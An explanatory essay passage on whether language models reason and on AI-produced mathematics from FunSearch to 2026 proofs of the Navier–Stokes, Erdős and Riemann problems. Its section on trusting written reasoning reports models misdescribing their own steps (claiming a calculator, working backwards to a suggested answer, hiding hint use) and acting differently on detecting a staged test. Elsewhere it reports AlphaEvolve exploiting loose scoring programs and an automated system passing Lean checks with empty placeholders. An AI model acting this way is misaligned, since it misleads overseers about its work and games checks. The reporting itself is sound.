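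The reward depends on the answer, so this procedure does not require the text to make sense to people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained this way without first being shown examples of worked solutions. During training, its score on an American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. Its text also mixed languages and was often hard to read. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became clearer and performance fell slightly.

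Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches new reasoning. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, models could solve at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. On this account, training mostly makes a model better at choosing among reasoning paths it could already take. A group at Nvidia replied that much longer training on more varied problems produced solutions the original model never found. Either way, the training starts with a model that learned from human writing, which may be why the reasoning text is usually still readable.

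### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely beyond a certain number. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method did not help much. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

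Critics soon found faults in the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and that the researchers had counted these as failures. He also argued that long lists of moves exceeded the limit on answer length. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when he asked for one. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests, and their results partly supported both sides. Models solved very large river puzzles that had solutions, but they still made mistakes with about eight discs, even when they could give their moves in stages.

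In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the current position and the instructions, and several copies voted on the result. Bostrom had proposed much the same for his poodles. As with the poodles, the success is better evidence of what the whole system can do than of what any one copy can do, and people had supplied the method.

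The dispute therefore gives little support to the idea that machines reason differently in kind. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in a list of 1,023 moves. But the models also gave up early on long puzzles when they had been given a reliable method, which seems unlike what a careful person would do.

### Whether imitation can be reasoning

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely words without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think this was fair for early models but no longer is. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from its own sounds, a reasoning model writes a step, uses it to reach the next one, finds mistakes and tries again. They argue that imitating a person who thinks aloud is a way of reasoning if it solves new problems, though it covers only part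 of what people do when they reason.

Kempt and Lavie's main concession is that the models lack common sense and experience of the world, which makes their reasoning brittle. Two problems may be worded alike but differ in a physical fact that any person would notice. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whom they discuss, conclude from this that such systems cannot achieve strict deduction. Felin and Holweg argue that people begin with theories about what causes what, and can therefore reject a claim as impossible even when the data seem to support it.

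The objection about experience is reasonable, but the conclusion about deduction is too strong, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on how it was found. Language models now write long proofs that pass a formal checker, and every step in those proofs is a deduction. A model that guesses its next step from probabilities can still guess a valid one, and people often find steps by hunch too.

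### Mistakes in common and mistakes apart

If machines reasoned entirely differently from people, one would expect them to find different problems hard. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models on logic problems. For example, an argument might say that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since grass also needs water and is not a flower. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and the models made the same kind of mistake.

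Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. This held both within types of problem, such as arithmetic or logic, and between them. The amount of text is only a rough measure of effort, but the match suggests that difficulty often lies in the problem itself, as Minsky would expect.

Other mistakes are much less human. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. A careful person who shifts the letters one at a time should do about equally well on both. In a follow-up study, the researchers tested o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason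 in steps. It did much better overall, but still scored about 92 per cent on the most likely messages and 47 per cent on the least likely. So a model that reasons in steps can still rely partly on how likely an answer sounds.

### Reasoning without text

When a model writes a word, it must discard most of what it has computed. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information. The list of numbers the model uses to choose it may have 4,000 entries of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits.

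In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested a language model that could reason without putting its steps into words. Instead of choosing a word at each step, the model passed its whole internal list of numbers back to its own input, and it produced text again only to give the answer. It did worse on school mathematics than a similar model that wrote out its steps, but better on a puzzle that required searching through many linked statements. The researchers found signs that one list could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model didn't have to commit to one path too early.

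People who reason on paper usually have to follow such paths one after another, but they could still write out each one, and Turing's clerk could carry out all the arithmetic. The difference is practical, though it could matter a great deal if a list combined thousands of paths. Ordinary language models also do some of their reasoning silently. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the workspace. Researchers could follow that calculation because its steps had names. Nobody knows whether the same method would work for a model trained for a long time to reason without words.

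### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A chain of thought is the easiest way to follow a model's reasoning, but it does not always match the computation inside the model. In the study that traced 36 + 59, the researchers also examined the written steps for harder problems. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated it as its written steps described. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and appears to have guessed. When a user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that led to it.

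Other researchers have tested this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the answer changes. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it. Their written steps are more reliable on problems they cannot solve without writing, because they need the text to store intermediate results. The workspace experiments also show that a model can make an assessment that affects its behaviour but never appears in its text. For instance, one model's workspace contained "fake" and "fictional" while it read a staged test, and the model behaved differently when the researchers suppressed those words.

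Language models still write most of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, published examples in which a model used common words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in senses that were hard to work out. These uses may be the start of a private shorthand or habits that training happened to reinforce. Researchers from several companies warned that year that more reinforcement learning, or a move to reasoning without text, could make the reasoning harder to read.

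A mathematical proof can be checked from its finished steps alone, so an unfaithful account of how the model found it does not affect the proof's validity.

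## 2023–2026: New mathematics from machines and who understands it

Language models can make many mistakes and still reach a correct result, as long as something catches the mistakes. The first researchers to get new mathematics from these models, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used a very simple check. In their system FunSearch, published in December 2023, a language model writes short computer programs and an ordinary program scores what they produce.

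### Programs that improve programs

Their best-known result is about cap sets, which appear in the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection of cards that contains no set is a cap set in dimension 4, and the largest possible one has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians also ask how large cap sets can be when there are more features.

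With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards. One way to avoid sets is to use only two of the three values of each feature, which gives 2⁸ = 256 cards. Any three different cards then have some feature in which exactly two of them match, so they can't form a set. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 cards.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch ran the program with each function, counted the cards kept, and gave the model some of the best functions so far to improve on. After a very large number of attempts, the program kept 512 cards using one of the functions.

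The functions were short enough to read, whereas a bare list of 512 cards would have explained as little as an endgame table. The researchers reworked the function for dimension 8 into an explicit description of four groups of 128 cards. Another function constructed a building block for cap sets in much higher dimensions. The researchers noticed that it divided 12 coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group changed nothing, a symmetry they had not built in. When they restricted later searches to objects with this symmetry, they could handle 24 coordinates. This let them prove that the largest cap sets grow at least as fast as about 2.2202ⁿ, where n is the dimension, up from the earlier figure of 2.2180ⁿ.

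In May 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which applies the same cycle to much longer programs. Its most discussed result is a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. Additions can sometimes replace multiplications. Multiplying the complex numbers a + bi and c + di the usual way takes four multiplications, for ac, bd, ad and bc, but three are enough because ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar saving for 2 × 2 matrices, with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For ordinary arithmetic, nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years with a scheme that also works when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such schemes, and the program found one with 48.

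Anyone with enough patience can check the scheme by multiplying it out. It used complex numbers, but about a month later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a change of coordinates that removed them and kept the number of multiplications at 48. So people understood the scheme well enough to transform it, though nobody seems to have explained why 48 multiplications are enough.

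Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported a larger trial in November 2025. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. It also found loopholes in some of the scoring programs, for example where they accepted answers that were too approximate. Its output on one problem, about sets of points in finite geometries, gave Tao the initial idea for a better construction, which he then proved in his own paper.

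These systems need a score that a computer can calculate, so they suit problems whose answer is a mathematical object. Most conjectures have no such score, and general-purpose language models made most of the progress on those.

### Three claims about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

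A real solution came in January 2026, when Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to settle problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The system produced a Lean file, which Nat Sothanaphan understood and rewrote as an ordinary proof the same month. The proof depends on the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In 1852 Ernst Kummer showed that the number of times a prime p divides this number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 5 there are 252 ways. In base 3, 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 with two carries, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice. The proof finds values of m that produce many carries for all the small primes at once. Sothanaphan noted that Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar strategies, so the idea was largely known.

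A much bigger result followed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is scaled so that a well-chosen distance, such as √65, becomes one unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point away from the edge has 16 others at this distance, for instance 8 steps across and 1 up, or 7 across and 4 up. Other distances give even more pairs on larger grids, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, for any fixed power greater than 1, the number of pairs should stay below n raised to that power once n is large enough.

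The model constructed arrangements that break this limit. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, explains that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, including class field towers, in which each number system in a series is built on the one before. Specialists had developed these towers decades earlier for quite different purposes, so the model combined known ideas in a new way.

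Nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, published a companion paper on the day of the announcement. They verified the argument and rewrote it so that other mathematicians could follow it. As Park stresses, they first had to discuss, simplify and improve what the machine had written. They had presumably received the argument before the announcement, so the dates don't show how long this work took.

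### A fluid that becomes infinitely fast

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was harder to absorb. The equations relate a fluid's acceleration to pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and any outside force. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. The official version allows a smooth outside force in a disproof, and OpenAI used one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the version without a force, which this proof doesn't settle.

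OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof after about 88 hours. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to read them. The finished proof is 166 pages long.

Anyone can invent a flow that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the "outside force". The trouble is that this leftover normally becomes infinite too. The Chinese mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren explain how the proof avoids this in two papers. The first is Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and it constructs the main flow. The second is Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with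 Smooth Forcing, Part II*, and it removes the infinite leftover. In outline, the construction works like this:

1. Start with a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. Each time its radius halves, its height nearly halves and its speed slightly more than doubles. The core then has about an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume. Its total energy therefore falls by about half, although its speed has no limit.
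2. Put this vortex into the equations. In a ring-shaped layer around the core, the flow fails to carry momentum inwards or outwards at the rate the equations require, and the shortfall grows without limit.
3. Add rapid waves, called pulses. A wave's velocity averages out to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not. If fluid spins faster whenever it moves outwards and slower whenever it moves inwards, for example, the wave carries spin outwards. The pulses supply the missing transport.
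4. Add smaller pulses and other corrections to reduce the remaining errors. Repeat this until only a smooth force is left.

The third step works only for some vortices. A pulse of strength a carries momentum in proportion to a², which is never negative. Two families of pulses can therefore supply only the kinds of transport that lie between their own, and the vortex must require one of those. The later corrections avoid this limit by adding a pulse of strength v to one of strength 1, which gives (1 + v)² = 1 + 2v + v². If v is −0.1, the 2v term lowers the transport by 0.2, and the v² term leaves an error of 0.01 for the next round.

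Lei and Ren relate these techniques to earlier work in which mathematicians used oscillations to supply a missing average in fluid equations, and others studied how a flow stretches short waves. In this proof, the vortex amplifies each pulse before viscosity damps it, so the pulses have to follow the flow they are meant to correct. The proof appears to be a new and difficult combination of known ideas.

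Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported two weeks after the announcement that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. Lei and Ren's first paper came out the same month and the second in November. They claim no original mathematics, but they introduce a simpler model to explain the vortex's core, and they reconstruct the pressure once per round of corrections, whereas OpenAI's version has intermediate reconstructions. Two specialists thus needed roughly two months to restate the proof in a form they could teach. Nobody seems to have used the proof's method on a new problem yet, which would be a further sign of understanding.

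Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also spent about a year working on related equations with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), they and a colleague say they supplied the ideas for adapting an earlier human proof and left delicate bookkeeping to the models. Claude's first version of one result was overly complicated. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, and OpenAI denies that it did.

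### What a Lean check guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if a small program, the kernel, can confirm every step from fixed axioms and rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. If several kernels accept a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms.

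A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists this first among four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wants people to ask. The others are whether Lean accepts the code without errors, whether the code ends in the theorem it claims, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in the kernel. Park describes two attempts to formalise the unit-distance proof. In one, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the other, a different team finished a formal proof, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems about class fields.

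Even a complete Lean proof may not support the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the school problem of showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the proof they had submitted was wrong.

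They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives (rates of change), and the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but confidence in the written proof has to come from readers like Lei and Ren.

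Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the team did.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

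Specialists were impressed by the claims but often dismayed by the writing. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that anyone who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". By the end of November, few of the 372 groups seem to have received a detailed public explanation like the one Lei and Ren gave of the Navier–Stokes proof.

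In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, that the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied that the roughly one million lines of Lean matched the problem, but they did not claim to "fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have completed this proof with more time and workers, and it did not require a new kind of mind.

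### A proof its author does not fully understand

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. A correct proof would also establish the October claim about 7/8, whatever the quality of that manuscript.

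Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary proof. He said that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes breakdown without any outside force. Nobody could fully check that paper yet because they had not released a file of numerical data it depends on.

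Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He warned that his summary of those steps might make no sense.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof one does not fully understand. Many mathematicians had already objected to the industry's methods. In September more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Park gives the fullest argument for this side: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." Park argues that a machine's proof becomes knowledge only when trained people can interpret, test and extend it. Such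 training takes years, and universities that cut it because machines can prove theorems will lose the people who could explain the proofs.

The number theorist Frank Calegari also tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." Borrowing Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

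Calegari is right that the proof is progress in one respect. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they would no longer depend on a guess. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true, and they still don't know. Heidari and Mohseni's label, verified but not yet understood, fits the proof well. The unit-distance and Navier–Stokes results suggest that understanding can come soon when specialists take up the work, which supports Calegari. They also support Park, since only people with long training could have done that work.

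### Whether any step was beyond the experts

As of the end of November 2026, nobody seems to have found a step or concept in a machine's proof that experts tried to learn and could not. This is partly because a Lean file has to define every concept it uses from earlier ones, back to the axioms. A proof therefore can't depend on an idea that exists only in a network's weights, as AlphaZero's choice of a chess move can. A person can look up what any term in the proof means, although the file need not explain why that term is useful.

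The proofs that people have explained also used mostly familiar concepts, such as carries, class field towers and waves in a shearing flow. This is limited evidence that machines reason like humans, because the models learned from human mathematics and were likely to use its concepts. People may also have chosen to rewrite the proofs that looked most readable. The manuscript that belonged in the bin could contain a strange new idea or merely bad writing. Gamburd discusses the suggestion that such texts are badly written rather than unreadable, but nobody has yet studied enough of them to judge.

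The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case, because no one has read all of it. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of its material should therefore be familiar to somebody. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reported on 29 November that one team had cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Those lines are still code that nobody has explained, but Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.
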